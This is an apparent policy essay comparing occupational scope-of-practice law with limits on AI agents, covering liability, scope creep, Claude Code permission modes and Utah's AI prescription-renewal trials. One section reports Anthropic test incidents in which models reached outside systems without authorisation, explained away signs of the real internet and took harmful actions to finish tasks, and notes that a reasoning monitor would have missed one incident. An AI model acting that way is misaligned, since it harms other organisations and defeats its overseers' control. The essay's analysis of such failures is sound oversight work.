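Revocation is more powerful against software than against a nurse, and more disruptive, because withdrawing an agent does more than leave a gap in one clinic's rota. It stops every copy that runs on the developer's servers, including those doing safe work for people who depend on it. A regulator that could only switch everything off might hesitate for months. Licensing law already allows a narrower sanction, the restricted licence, under which a nurse may keep working but not, for example, give injections. A regulator could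 similarly order the developer to disable one function, and require deployers to keep enough staff to take over the cases it handled. Neither order would reach copies of an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run.

### Blocking an act in advance

The law tells a nurse what she may not do and punishes her if she does it, but it cannot physically stop her. Software can block an agent's action beforehand, as the payment service does when the kitchenware shop's agent tries to refund too much, so deterrence isn't needed. Each blocked attempt also leaves a record that the deployer can review every morning, whereas boards rarely hear about a nurse who nearly exceeded her scope.

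This is the best reason to expect limits on agents could work better than limits on people, provided the block is actually in place. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models were also running without the safeguards that come with the released versions, as is standard in such tests.

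Anthropic believes that properly isolated test environments would have prevented the incidents. It also faults the models, which tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet and took harmful actions to finish their tasks. The written limit described a technical barrier that did not exist, so both limits failed.

The incidents also show that violations can be repeated and discovered late. In one, four separate runs of the same model attacked the same target. Another took place in January, but Anthropic missed it in its first search of the records and found it only in August. When Anthropic later tested its monitoring tools, its new live monitors reliably blocked this behaviour. A different monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed one of the incidents because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. It is therefore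 safer to block an agent based on its actions, such as connecting to an outside address, than on its explanation.

Deployers can test for this kind of failure before an agent starts work. Someone logs in with the agent's account, attempts a few forbidden acts and confirms that the system blocks them, then repeats the test after every change. The test takes perhaps an hour. A person has to be responsible for running it, so even a perfect technical limit depends on someone who answers for its configuration.

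### Developer, deployer and supervising professional

Legislators have mostly left open who is responsible when AI causes harm. *Governing AI in Mental Health* (Shumate, Rozenblit and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 143 state bills from January 2022 to May 2025 that could affect AI in mental health care. Of these, 100 included some civil penalty, but only 11 allocated malpractice liability or responsibility for harm. Twelve tied violations to professional discipline, and 17 authorised oversight by licensing boards. Only 20 of the 143 bills had become law.

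Liability deters only a party that can both prevent the harm and suffer from the penalty:

| Party | What it can prevent | What it can lose | When the threat fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Faults in the model that recur wherever people use it | Damages, fines, sales | It is insolvent, or its contracts pass the cost to others |
| Deployer | Excessive permissions, wrong settings, unsuitable tasks | Damages, insurance cover, customers | It cannot inspect the model or test it properly |
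| Supervising professional | Visible errors in the cases they review | Their licence and reputation | They have too many cases or too little authority |

Character Technologies illustrates the developer's row. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that the company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Two days later, 40 attorneys general filed a notice in the case, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They fear that a buyer could reverse the safety measures the company had adopted voluntarily. Bankruptcy generally does not prevent a state from seeking an order to stop unlawful conduct, but it makes money hard to collect, so even a large fine has little effect on a company that already cannot pay its debts. Compulsory insurance would help, partly because an insurer would want to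 see test results before it set a price.

Boards can most easily discipline the supervising professional, who is the only party with a licence to lose. But holding that person solely responsible has limited value. A physician with twenty seconds for each case cannot prevent many errors, however severe the penalty, and a harsh rule would probably lead careful physicians to refuse the job. It is also unclear which profession should supervise. In a talk summarised in FSBPT's *Navigating the AI Frontier*, Frank Meyers, a lawyer for the Federation of State Medical Boards, asks who is practising physical therapy when a nurse oversees an AI application that provides it. The application has no licence, and the nurse's licence is for different work. Treating the application's authority as delegated would give a clear answer, because nurses cannot delegate work outside their own scope.

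Suppose twelve clinics use an agent that explains blood test results to patients and tells them whether to see a doctor. After the developer updates it, the agent misreads one laboratory's units and tells 400 patients with failing kidneys that all is well. The developer should have tested the update on reports from that laboratory. The clinics had left off a setting that would have kept the old version until they had tried the new one. A physician at one clinic checked 20 messages and approved two of the wrong ones.

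A harmed patient can't be expected to find out which of these failures mattered most. It would probably be fairest for the patient to claim from the clinic, as with an employee's negligence, and for the clinic to recover the developer's share. The physician would answer to the board only for careless review, and only if the clinic had allowed enough time to read the messages. Both the clinic and the developer would then have a reason to prevent the next error. But if the developer's contract rules out such claims, the clinics pay for everything, and the developer loses little, although only it could have corrected the fault for all twelve clinics. Legislators who want the fourth premise to hold for agents would have to limit those contract terms.

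## Disputes over widening a scope

When the limits on what a nurse or an AI agent may do are widened, people often call it "scope creep", a phrase with two meanings. Physicians' organisations use it for a contested change of law, such as a bill that lets pharmacists treat strep throat. It can also mean drift in daily practice, where staff gradually take on tasks that nobody decided to give them. Legislators debate and vote on a bill, but drift can go on for years before anyone asks whether it is safe.

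### Physicians against wider scopes

The AMA opposes wider scopes of practice mainly because of differences in training. Its *Oppose federal legislation that expands health care provider scope of practice* (2023) describes medicine as a high-stakes field that needs the education and expertise of a physician-led team. Part of the worry is that a less trained practitioner would miss things a physician would notice. For example, a pharmacist can supply an antiviral after a positive flu test, but the test won't show whether the patient also has pneumonia.

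O'Reilly (2025), in *More than 150 scope-creep bills defeated in 2025*, gives the AMA's count of the bills that failed that year:

| Occupation | What the bills would have allowed | Bills defeated |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse practitioners | Work with less physician involvement or none, and added tasks such as signing death certificates | 33 in 15 states |
| Physician assistants | Work with less supervision or none | 22 in 13 states |
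| Nurse anaesthetists | Anaesthesia and pain care without a physician's oversight | 20 in 12 states |
| Pharmacists | Diagnosis and prescribing, usually after a simple test | More than a dozen in 8 states |
| Optometrists | Surgery or injections in the eye | 11 in 8 states |

Some bills passed, but the AMA doesn't say how many, so its success rate is unclear. The AMA also cites a survey in which 95% of voters said a physician's involvement in diagnosis and treatment was important to them. That result doesn't show whether they would wait three weeks for a physician if a nurse practitioner could see them tomorrow.

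Nurse practitioners reply that the law should recognise the training they already have. Rapsilber (2025), writing for nurse practitioners who own or work in nurse-led clinics in *Harmful Barriers to Healthcare Competition*, wants their education and training, rather than a statutory definition, to determine their scope. AACN (2025), which represents nursing schools, cites a federal report calling for clinicians to be allowed to practise "to the top of their license". Nurse practitioners can also point to the research on full-practice states, which found better access without lower quality.

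Pharmacists mostly argue that a wider scope would improve access to care. Many people live near a pharmacy that is open in the evening, and flu antivirals work best within about two days of the first symptoms. This is a good argument for letting pharmacists treat flu, but a weaker one for the "minor conditions" that some of the bills cover, because a pharmacist has to determine that a condition is minor before treating it.

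### What restrictions do to wages and prices

Both sides have money at stake. *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (Kleiner, Marier and colleagues, 2016) compared states with different rules for nurse practitioners. Where nurse practitioners had more independence, they earned more and physicians earned less, which suggests that the two professions compete for some of the same work. Stricter rules raised the price of a well-child visit (a routine check-up) by 3 to 16 percent.

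Kleiner and colleagues found no evidence that the rules affected outcomes related to quality and safety. An earlier version of the paper named two of these outcomes, infant mortality and malpractice insurance premiums. Both are imprecise measures of a check-up's quality, since a nurse practitioner could miss a child's hearing problem without affecting either.

Kleiner (2017), in *The influence of occupational licensing and regulation*, finds little evidence that licensing has improved quality in many fields, and wants governments to weigh costs and benefits before adding rules. Kleiner and Soltas (2022) complicate this a little in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, which studies occupations that only some states license. They estimate that licensing destroys about 12 percent of the value an occupation creates for workers and consumers together, but that consumers'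 willingness to pay more for licensed work offset 80 percent of the higher prices. Every state licenses physicians and nurses, so the welfare estimate is weak evidence about the effects of abolishing their licences.

### How legislators decide

Most of these disputes end in a state legislature, where lawmakers face organised pressure as well as evidence. The AMA's Scope of Practice Partnership has given $5 million in grants to campaigns against wider scopes, and the AMA has promised it another $1 million a year (O'Reilly, 2026, *What tops the state advocacy agenda for doctors in 2026*). In New York, a grant paid for radio advertisements against proposals in the governor's budget (Becker's ASC, *How one state is fighting scope creep*).

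In 2025 the Texas Legislature passed a bill to stop the state's medical board from acting against other licensed health professionals who practise medicine without a medical licence. *2025 Legislative Wrap-Up* (West, 2025) reports that physicians and their supporters sent the governor more than 2,500 messages, and that he vetoed the bill on the last possible day. He argued that the bill would make it harder to protect public health, and he may have been right. But the number of messages is evidence of how well physicians had organised, not of whether patients were at risk.

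Money can also be a reason to widen a scope. Tennessee promised changes to its scope laws when it applied for a federal rural health grant. TAPA's *2026 Legislative Update* (2026), from the state's physician assistants, warned that the federal government could take money back if the legislature failed to pass a bill that included more independence for them. A legislator might sensibly vote for the bill to keep the money, without having a view on whether physician assistants need supervision.

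In a sunrise review, a state agency studies a proposal to license an occupation or widen its scope, so that legislators have evidence before they vote. In Nebraska, a technical committee, the state board of health and a senior health official each review the proposal in turn, but the legislature can ignore their advice. The FTC supported a 2018 Nebraska bill that required reviewers to look for the least restrictive rule that would protect consumers from substantiated harm. According to Norton Rose Fulbright, the FTC also warned that self-interested boards could misuse such reviews to protect restrictions.

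Much of the argument is about who bears the burden of proof. In a letter to a Mississippi senator, Edwards (2026), the acting head of the FTC's policy office, discussed a bill to let nurse midwives deliver the babies of low-risk mothers without a physician's agreement. Edwards advised legislators to consider the opponents' financial interests and to ask whether "credible evidence" supports their safety concerns. The AMA would put the burden on the midwives. When the evidence is thin, the side with the burden loses, so legislators who assign it differently can reach opposite conclusions from the same studies.

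### Teeth whitening in North Carolina

Licensing boards can restrict a scope without any new law. North Carolina dentists began whitening teeth in the 1990s. By 2003, non-dentists were offering the same service for less, often in shopping malls. Dentists complained to the state's dental board. Few mentioned harm to consumers, and most were concerned about the low prices.

State law required six of the board's eight members to be practising dentists, elected by other dentists. The law did not mention teeth whitening. The board could have proposed a rule on whitening, but an independent commission would have reviewed the rule. Instead, from 2006, the board sent at least 47 letters telling whitening businesses and manufacturers to stop and warning that unlicensed dentistry is a crime. It also wrote to mall operators, and the whitening businesses left the market.

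The FTC charged the board with unfair competition and rejected its safety defence, citing "a wealth of evidence" that whitening by non-dentists was safe. The board replied that federal antitrust law does not apply to a state acting as a state. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against the board. ABA Journal's *SCOTUS smiles on nondentist teeth whiteners, allows antitrust action against dentistry board* explains that when people who work in an occupation control its board, the board is immune only if the state has clearly adopted the restriction as its policy and actively supervises how the board applies it. The dissenting justices thought that a state agency keeps its immunity even when dentists run it.

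Under the Court's ruling, a dental board with dentists on it must have somebody outside the occupation review its actions if it wants immunity. Dentists can still sit on these boards, and a legislature can still vote to reserve teeth whitening for dentists. Enforcement is patchy. An FTC official said in June 2026 that the agency had renewed its interest in licensing but had limited resources for it (Wilts, 2026, *US FTC again targeting occupation-licensing barriers, official says*).

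Software companies have received similar letters. In 2008 the North Carolina State Bar accused LegalZoom, which sells legal documents online, of unauthorised practice. Above the Law noted that the two were still in court when the dental decision came out. They settled later in 2015. A company that sells an AI agent for legal or dental work could face the same treatment, even if its product is safe.

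### Pharmacists' powers during COVID-19

In 2020 the federal health department used an emergency law, the PREP Act, to override state limits on pharmacists. It first let them order and give COVID-19 tests, then routine childhood vaccines for anyone aged three to 18, and then COVID-19 vaccines. In July 2022 the FDA let them prescribe Paxlovid, a COVID-19 antiviral. Before prescribing it, they had to check the patient's kidney and liver function and other medicines, and refer the patient if they could not get that information.

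Pharmacists' federal authority to give routine childhood vaccines lapsed when the public health emergency ended in May 2023, though many states had by then allowed them to do so under state law. The federal authority for COVID-19 tests and for COVID-19 and flu vaccines continued. In December 2024 the department extended it to the end of 2029, by which time the emergency measure will have lasted nearly ten years.

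That may be reasonable, since pharmacists have given very many of these vaccines. But the decision to let a power expire changes once patients depend on the service. In 2020 the question was whether pharmacists could vaccinate safely. By 2024 an official who let the power lapse would also have had to explain where those patients should go instead.

### Two orderly ways to widen a scope

Since 1972, California's Health Workforce Pilot Projects have let organisations test a wider scope before the legislature votes on it. An organisation applies to the state's health workforce agency, which can suspend the usual limits for named sites and trainees. Trainees learn the task and perform it on patients who consent, while the organisation collects data on the results.

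A California project trained nurse practitioners, midwives and physician assistants to perform early aspiration abortions, which only physicians could then perform in the state. Weitz and colleagues (2013) compared 11,487 procedures. Complications, nearly all minor, followed 1.8 percent of the procedures by the newly trained group and 0.9 percent of those by physicians. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a difference of up to two percentage points, so they judged the expansion safe, and the legislature changed the law that year. A critic could object that twice the complication rate is too high, but because the researchers had stated their margin beforehand, the critic and the legislature could at least argue about the same number.

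Under AB 890, a 2020 California law, nurse practitioners qualify individually for wider authority. A nationally certified nurse practitioner must first complete three years of full-time practice, or 4,600 hours, with physicians or experienced nurse practitioners as mentors. She may then work without physician-approved procedures, but only in a clinic, hospital or group where at least one physician also practises. After about three more years in that role, she can apply to work alone. The first nurse practitioners reached that stage in 2026. They must still refer patients whose problems are beyond their training.

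Other states set different hour requirements for nurse practitioners, from 750 in Colorado to 5,000 in New Jersey. For physician assistants, the AMA's April 24, 2026 update also lists over 4,000 hours in Maine and three years of at least 1,800 hours each in Virginia. California's 4,600 hours for nurse practitioners are about six times Colorado's requirement, and differences in how hard patients are to treat can't explain that gap. The figures look more like the results of negotiation than measurements of how long it takes to become safe. Hours also measure only time at work, so a nurse practitioner could complete all 4,600 without seeing a single case of a dangerous but rare disease.

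### Drift in daily practice

Suppose a clinic's nurse calls patients with their blood test results. One busy afternoon she asks the medical assistant to make the calls about normal results. The calls go well, so the assistant starts making them every day. A patient asks whether to stop taking her iron tablets, and the assistant, who has heard the nurse answer that question many times, tells her. A year later the nurse leaves, and her replacement learns that the assistant "does the results". The assistant now gives medical advice, though nobody decided that she should.

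Each step was small and saved time, and nothing went wrong, which made the next step look safe. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in a study of how NASA came to accept damaged seals on the space shuttle before the *Challenger* disaster. A lack of accidents is weak evidence of safety when the dangerous case is rare. The assistant's advice about iron might harm no one until it is given to a patient whose anaemia comes from a bleeding tumour.

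Drift also happens within a licence. O'Reilly reports that most nurse practitioners train for primary care, but the AMA's survey found that many move into other specialties without extra formal training or certification. State law often doesn't prevent this, because the licence covers a broad category of patients. According to the AMA's *Jan. 16, 2026* update, those who move rely heavily on physicians to train them on the job. The AMA concludes that states should keep supervision. But the same survey answers also suggest that many nurse practitioners do get training when they switch, and the AMA is not a neutral source because it campaigns against wider scopes.

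### How users loosen an agent's permissions

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked users to approve each action by default. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how people use it, found that new users let it run without manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with hundreds of sessions did so in over 40 percent. Anthropic suggests that part of the increase may come from users changing the settings to give the agent more independence as they learn what it can do. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Many had therefore switched from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in.

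Newer figures look less like the result of considered choices. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission requests. They reject 39 percent of the agent's plans, so they do read some things carefully. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets the agent run some commands without asking, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Most of these rules are much broader than they look. A user tired of approving small Python scripts may allow all Python programs, but since a Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger, this in practice lets the agent do almost anything. The medical assistant's job took a year to widen this far, while an agent's takes one click, and the rule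 stays in a settings file after the user has forgotten it.

Anthropic responded by replacing most of the requests with an automated check. In "auto mode", a classifier examines each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. While auto mode is on, the very broad rules do not apply. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. On 14 August 2026, a week after the announcement, auto mode became the default for new sessions on several plans, though users who had chosen another default could keep it.

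The evidence for the change is fairly strong. In one experiment, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous request among ordinary ones. The testers caught 13.6 percent of the dangerous requests, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 requests. Adding their review to auto mode would hardly have helped, because they caught only six commands that auto mode missed.

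The testers were working on code that wasn't theirs, so they had less to lose than a developer whose own database was at risk. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may use different modes for different jobs. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

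### Do limits move on evidence?

The fifth premise of the analogy is that evidence settles disputes over widening a scope. In the professions, this is true of California's pilot projects but only partly true elsewhere. The dental board drove out a service that the FTC considered safe, because the board members who made the decision were losing customers to it. Evidence also had little to do with the widening of the medical assistant's job.

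AI agents also face objections from incumbents. Utah's medical licensing board has objected to the state's trial of AI prescribing, and its concerns may be sound even though physicians compete with the product. The AMA demands both evidence and physician control. According to Bruce (2026), in *AMA*, its framework of October 2026 holds that agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence. Its June policy, quoted in *AMA adopts policy pushing back on AI* (2026), calls for auditable safety data but also for AI tools to work "at the direction of the treating physician". A developer can meet the demand for evidence with a good trial, but no trial result could satisfy the demand for physician direction, so legislators should judge that demand as a permanent limit.

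Sellers of AI agents push in the other direction, toward a wider scope. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode completed about 25 percent more code changes, so it benefits commercially from a permission that it also designed, tested and switched on by default. It hired outside testers for part of the work and published the results, which is more than many boards do. But a nurse practitioner who wants more independence has to persuade a legislature over physicians' objections, while a software company can change a default for all its users in a week, and a less careful company could do so with no evidence.

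### What a wider permission should require

Suppose the kitchenware shop wants to raise its refund agent's limit from $80 to $200. Clerks now handle the claims between those amounts, about 20 a day. For 15 days, the agent could record what it would do with each of these claims while the clerks decide without seeing its answer. The shop should settle beforehand what counts as a serious error and how many it will accept, as the California researchers did. If the agent makes no serious errors in the 300 claims, the shop can be 95 percent confident that its true rate of serious errors on similar claims is below 1 percent.

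Future claims may differ from those. Once people learn that software pays $200 without a clerk, more of them will send false claims. The shop therefore needs a separate daily cap on the larger refunds and should keep asking a random sample of customers to return the broken item.

The head of customer service and the finance manager should both sign off on widening the agent's scope. The head of customer service is probably under pressure to cut costs, whereas the finance manager has to account for the losses. The decision shouldn't belong to the vendor, which earns more when the agent does more, or to the clerks, who may lose work. In programming tools, the worst person to ask is the user whose work the agent has just interrupted. A deployer could let that user approve a single action on the spot but require a separate request, later, for any permanent rule.

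The new limit should expire after 90 days and return to $80 unless both managers renew it. Otherwise it would stay in force until somebody objected, even if nobody had decided to keep it. The managers should also keep enough trained clerks to take back the larger claims, or they will be unable to let the permission lapse after 90 days.

The 300 claims are evidence about the current version of the model, which the developer may replace with one that reads photos better but is easier to persuade. Unlike a hospital with a new nurse, the shop can run the new version through the saved claims in an hour. This works well for decisions based on a fixed file but badly for conversations, because the new version may ask a customer different questions and the saved answers won't fit.

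An update can also take the decision away from the managers. When the developer changes the model, the agent keeps its account and $200 limit, though nobody at the shop has agreed to give the new version that limit. The shop should insist on notice and on keeping the old version until the shop has finished its own tests. During those tests, the new version would have the $80 limit only if it had already passed the tests for that limit. Otherwise, it would have no authority to pay.

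Ending the permission when the model version changes is safe, but it can make the evidence impossible to collect. A clinic whose agent adjusts a drug for an uncommon disease might see two suitable patients a week, and would need almost three years to reach 300. Developers often replace a model much sooner. The clinic could stay on the old version and miss security fixes, or accept the new one on less evidence. It would do better to pool its results with other clinics that use the same version for the same task. At the same rate, 30 clinics would reach 300 patients in about five weeks.

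## Utah's trials of AI prescribing

Utah is testing AI prescribing on real patients before it decides what the law should allow. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can sign a regulatory mitigation agreement that suspends named rules for one company's AI trial. The agency that regulates the work must also sign. In medicine, this is the Division of Professional Licensing, which disciplines Utah's physicians, nurses and pharmacists. *Utah is studying AI in the wild today* (Banta, 2026) describes this as a learn-as-it-goes approach, in which officials study products in use to work out which rules the state needs.

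The office's first clinical agreement was with Doctronic, a company that runs a free medical chatbot and sells video visits with physicians. The company's chief executive and the two state directors signed it on 23 and 24 October 2025.

### What Doctronic's AI may renew

When a prescription runs out, a licensed prescriber generally has to authorise more. Tanner (2026), in *States split on regulating AI in medicine*, notes that patients may struggle to see a clinician just for this, particularly where clinicians are scarce. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets Doctronic's AI renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but not start a new drug or change a dose. The AI may renew only drugs on a fixed list of about 190 common medicines, for conditions such as high blood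 pressure, asthma, diabetes and depression. The list excludes controlled substances.

Each request goes through five steps:

1. An outside company verifies the patient's identity.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose and matches the name to the patient.
3. The software looks up the prescription through Surescripts, a network that shares prescription records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it passes the case to a Utah-licensed provider.
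4. The AI asks the patient about the condition, side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent laboratory tests.
5. The AI sends the renewal to the patient's pharmacy or escalates the case to a physician.

The AI must escalate when a case is complex, the information conflicts or the patient may be having complications from the drug. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that an AI system produced the renewal and can refer it to one of Doctronic's physicians. Patients pay $4 for each renewal, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

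The first three steps use evidence that a patient can't easily get wrong, but the fourth depends largely on what the patient knows. Suppose a woman takes metformin for diabetes, and a hospital blood test last month showed that her kidneys are failing, but nobody has told her yet. Metformin can now build up dangerously in her body. But her dispensing record looks normal and she feels well, so the AI may well renew the drug.

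### A promise not to enforce

Doctronic's AI operates in Utah under an agreement rather than a licence. The Division promises not to act against the company for unauthorised practice while the company keeps to the agreement. Either side can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, which also ends the promise. A nurse whom a board wants to suspend can demand a hearing first, but a company in Utah's programme has no property right in taking part, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The state can therefore withdraw an AI system's authority much faster than it could revoke a licence.

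Each renewal also carries the name of a licensed physician. The Division promises not to discipline a physician whose only part in a renewal was to be the named prescriber, as long as the physician had no direct contact with the patient or another provider. The promise probably doesn't cover a physician who reviews a case carelessly, since reviewing goes beyond being the named prescriber. Once the AI sends renewals without prior review, one physician's name could be on thousands of prescriptions they have never seen. In ordinary delegation, such as a Texas physician's to a medical assistant, the physician remains responsible for what the assistant does. The office says in its FAQ that the licensing standards for the professionals in its trials are "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with the Division's promise.

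The promise doesn't affect lawsuits. A patient can still sue Doctronic, and the company must compensate the state for any claims that arise from its work. But Doctronic's terms of service initially said that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May 2026, months after patients had begun using the service, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy objected in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). It proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. The FAQ now says that companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, and that they must insure themselves or buy malpractice cover that includes AI.

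### Three phases of review

Under the signed agreement, physicians review less of the AI's work as the trial progresses:

| Phase | Cases | When a physician looks | Highest error rate still plausible if physicians find no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Before the renewal goes to the pharmacy | 1.2% |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Afterwards, in every case | 0.3% |
| Three | Everyone else | Afterwards, for 5–10% of renewals each month | Depends on the number reviewed |

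The last column uses 95% confidence. If the AI gets a proportion *p* of renewals wrong, the chance of seeing no errors in 250 cases is (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1.2%, so the AI could complete the first phase without an error and still get about 120 of the next 10,000 renewals wrong. After 1,000 cases without an error, the figure is about 30. Both calculations assume that the physicians recognise every error, which the metformin case makes doubtful.

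Dinsmore describes a first phase of 250 renewals in each drug class, while the signed agreement bases it on 250 patients in total. According to the office's FAQ, the state has since changed the rule, and each group of medicines now moves to phase two separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. The drug list has at least nine classes, so if the new rule uses those classes, physicians will have to approve at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance.

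This change is an improvement. Suppose that 2% of patients ask for a blood thinner. Under the original rule, physicians would have seen about five such requests before the AI could send them directly to pharmacies, and five cases without an error can't rule out an error rate of 45%. The state could have learned very little about how the AI handled blood thinners from a good record with cholesterol drugs.

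The third phase provides much weaker protection. If one renewal in 1,000 is wrong and physicians review 5% of renewals, they will see, on average, one of the 20 errors in every 20,000 renewals. No physician will review the other 19 patients' renewals. If physicians reviewed 10%, they would see an average of one error per 10,000 renewals, or one every five months at 2,000 renewals a month.

Sampling is also slow to detect a sudden change at this volume. If an update raised the error rate tenfold, to one in 100, physicians reviewing 100 of the month's 2,000 renewals would have a 63% chance of seeing at least one error that month. The chance would reach 95% after three months, and by then about 60 patients would have received a wrong renewal. Doctronic is expected to keep improving its AI with the results of the trial, but the agreement has no rule that restarts the count of 250 after an update.

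As further safeguards, a second language model checks every Doctronic conversation, and physicians analyse the escalated cases each quarter. The second model could detect a dangerous combination of drugs that the first had missed, but it could not take account of blood test results that neither model has seen.

### Legion's pass marks

Doctronic's agreement specifies what the company must measure in each phase but sets no required score. Utah's agreement with Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric drugs such as common antidepressants, is more specific. Legion's AI may not renew controlled substances, benzodiazepines or antipsychotics, and it must escalate at once if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy.

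Physicians review Legion's first 250 requests in advance and must agree with the AI on more than 98% of them, which allows at most four disagreements. They review the next 1,000 afterwards and must agree on more than 99%, which allows at most nine.

An AI that disagreed with physicians in 2% of cases would have about a 44% chance of passing the first test, and at 3% it would have a 13% chance. An AI with a 2% disagreement rate would pass the much stricter second test less than 1% of the time, but up to 1,000 patients could receive their drugs without prior review before it failed.

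A high rate of agreement may also be weak evidence of the AI's good judgement. Suppose physicians would refuse one renewal in 100. Software that approved everything would disagree with them in only two or three of 250 cases, and would pass the first test about 89% of the time. Doctronic's agreement partly deals with this by requiring separate agreement rates for the requests that the AI accepts and those it denies. A stronger test would add invented patients whom the AI ought to refuse, since real ones are rare.

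TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that urgent cases should reach a clinician's queue within "24 business hours". If a business day has eight hours, that is three working days, and a patient with suicidal thoughts on a Friday evening would need emergency help much sooner.

### The medical board asks for a suspension

Doctronic's proposal described the trial as a chance for the state medical board to learn, and promised to share results with it. But the board had no part in the decision, and in a letter of 20 April 2026 it complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The letter even gives the date of the agreement as 6 January, when the state announced it, though the parties had signed more than two months earlier.

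In the letter, 11 of the board's 14 members asked the state to suspend the programme immediately. They argued that a refill is a clinical decision, because each time somebody has to check the dose, look for side effects and interactions, and confirm that the drug still works. Without that check, they said, patients might stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. They also accused the state of letting AI or financial motives override its duty to protect patients.

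The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the two directors wrote that the trial was still in phase one, so a physician approved every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. They added that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the state had no financial interest in the result. They also reminded the board that it only advises the Division and should make such recommendations in public meetings.

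The reply is a fairly good answer to the demand for an immediate suspension, since a human prescriber was still making the final decision. It is a weaker answer to the board members' underlying objection. They think every refill needs a clinical reassessment, while the later phases are meant to test whether most refills can be approved without one by a physician. A physician's approval in phase one does not guarantee a proper reassessment either. A physician who sees only the metformin patient's answers and dispensing record would probably approve her renewal too.

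In its May *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), the consumer group Public Citizen supported the board. The state didn't suspend the trial, but it gave the board a larger role. The board now has a working group on AI that meets regularly with the office and comments on proposals before approval. In the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the board, the office asked the board to help with about 40 new proposals and to assess several long-term models of regulation, including a form of licence for the AI itself.

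### Whether the AI needs the patient's health record

The office took up the problem of missing information in its May memorandum. A dispensing record shows which drugs a patient has collected. A full health record may also contain kidney tests, blood pressure readings, a new diagnosis or a note that a specialist has stopped the drug. The office considered three options:

- **A:** Doctronic could renew a prescription only after retrieving the patient's record or arranging a free video visit with a clinician.
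- **B:** Doctronic would have to recommend one of these on the first or second visit. If the patient declined, it could continue but would have to record why.
- **C:** Nothing would change.

The office recommended option B, arguing mainly that human prescribers often lack the full record too. Video services renew drugs for patients whose records they have never seen, and clinicians in busy practices approve queues of requests with little individual review. A Utah pharmacist can give an emergency refill without calling the prescriber. The office also worried that option A might exclude many of the people the trial could help most, since 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. The memorandum cites an estimate linking missed medicines to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States.

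The comparison with pharmacists is weaker than it looks. An emergency refill covers 30 days or the quantity last dispensed, and the pharmacist may know the patient. Doctronic's AI can renew a drug for 90 days, and can do so repeatedly up to a limit. The memorandum acknowledges that a full record matters most in long-term treatment, which is what the trial covers.

The office also argued that the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list includes metformin, and the memorandum itself names kidney function as relevant to that drug. It later proposes a recent blood test before the AI renews chlorthalidone, a drug for high blood pressure. It also proposes questions about bleeding before every refill, current laboratory results and regular visits to a physician for patients taking the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban or the antiplatelet drug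 clopidogrel. These precautions are sensible, but they imply the list was less cautious than the office claimed.

The drug list has since shrunk. The memorandum proposed removing flecainide, which treats an irregular heartbeat, and the FAQ confirms that it is gone. Butalbital, a barbiturate in some headache pills, is also gone. Barbiturates can be addictive, so the ban on controlled substances had left at least one drug on the list that people might misuse.

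### Results and the end of the first term

Deseret News (2026) reported Doctronic's claim that its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time. The figure comes from a study that Doctronic's chief executive co-wrote and the company attached to its proposal. The study compared the AI with clinicians in 500 urgent-care video visits. Their treatment plans agreed in 99.2% of cases, but their leading diagnoses matched in only 81%. Urgent care is a different task from renewing a long-term drug, so the study provides little evidence about how safe the renewals are.

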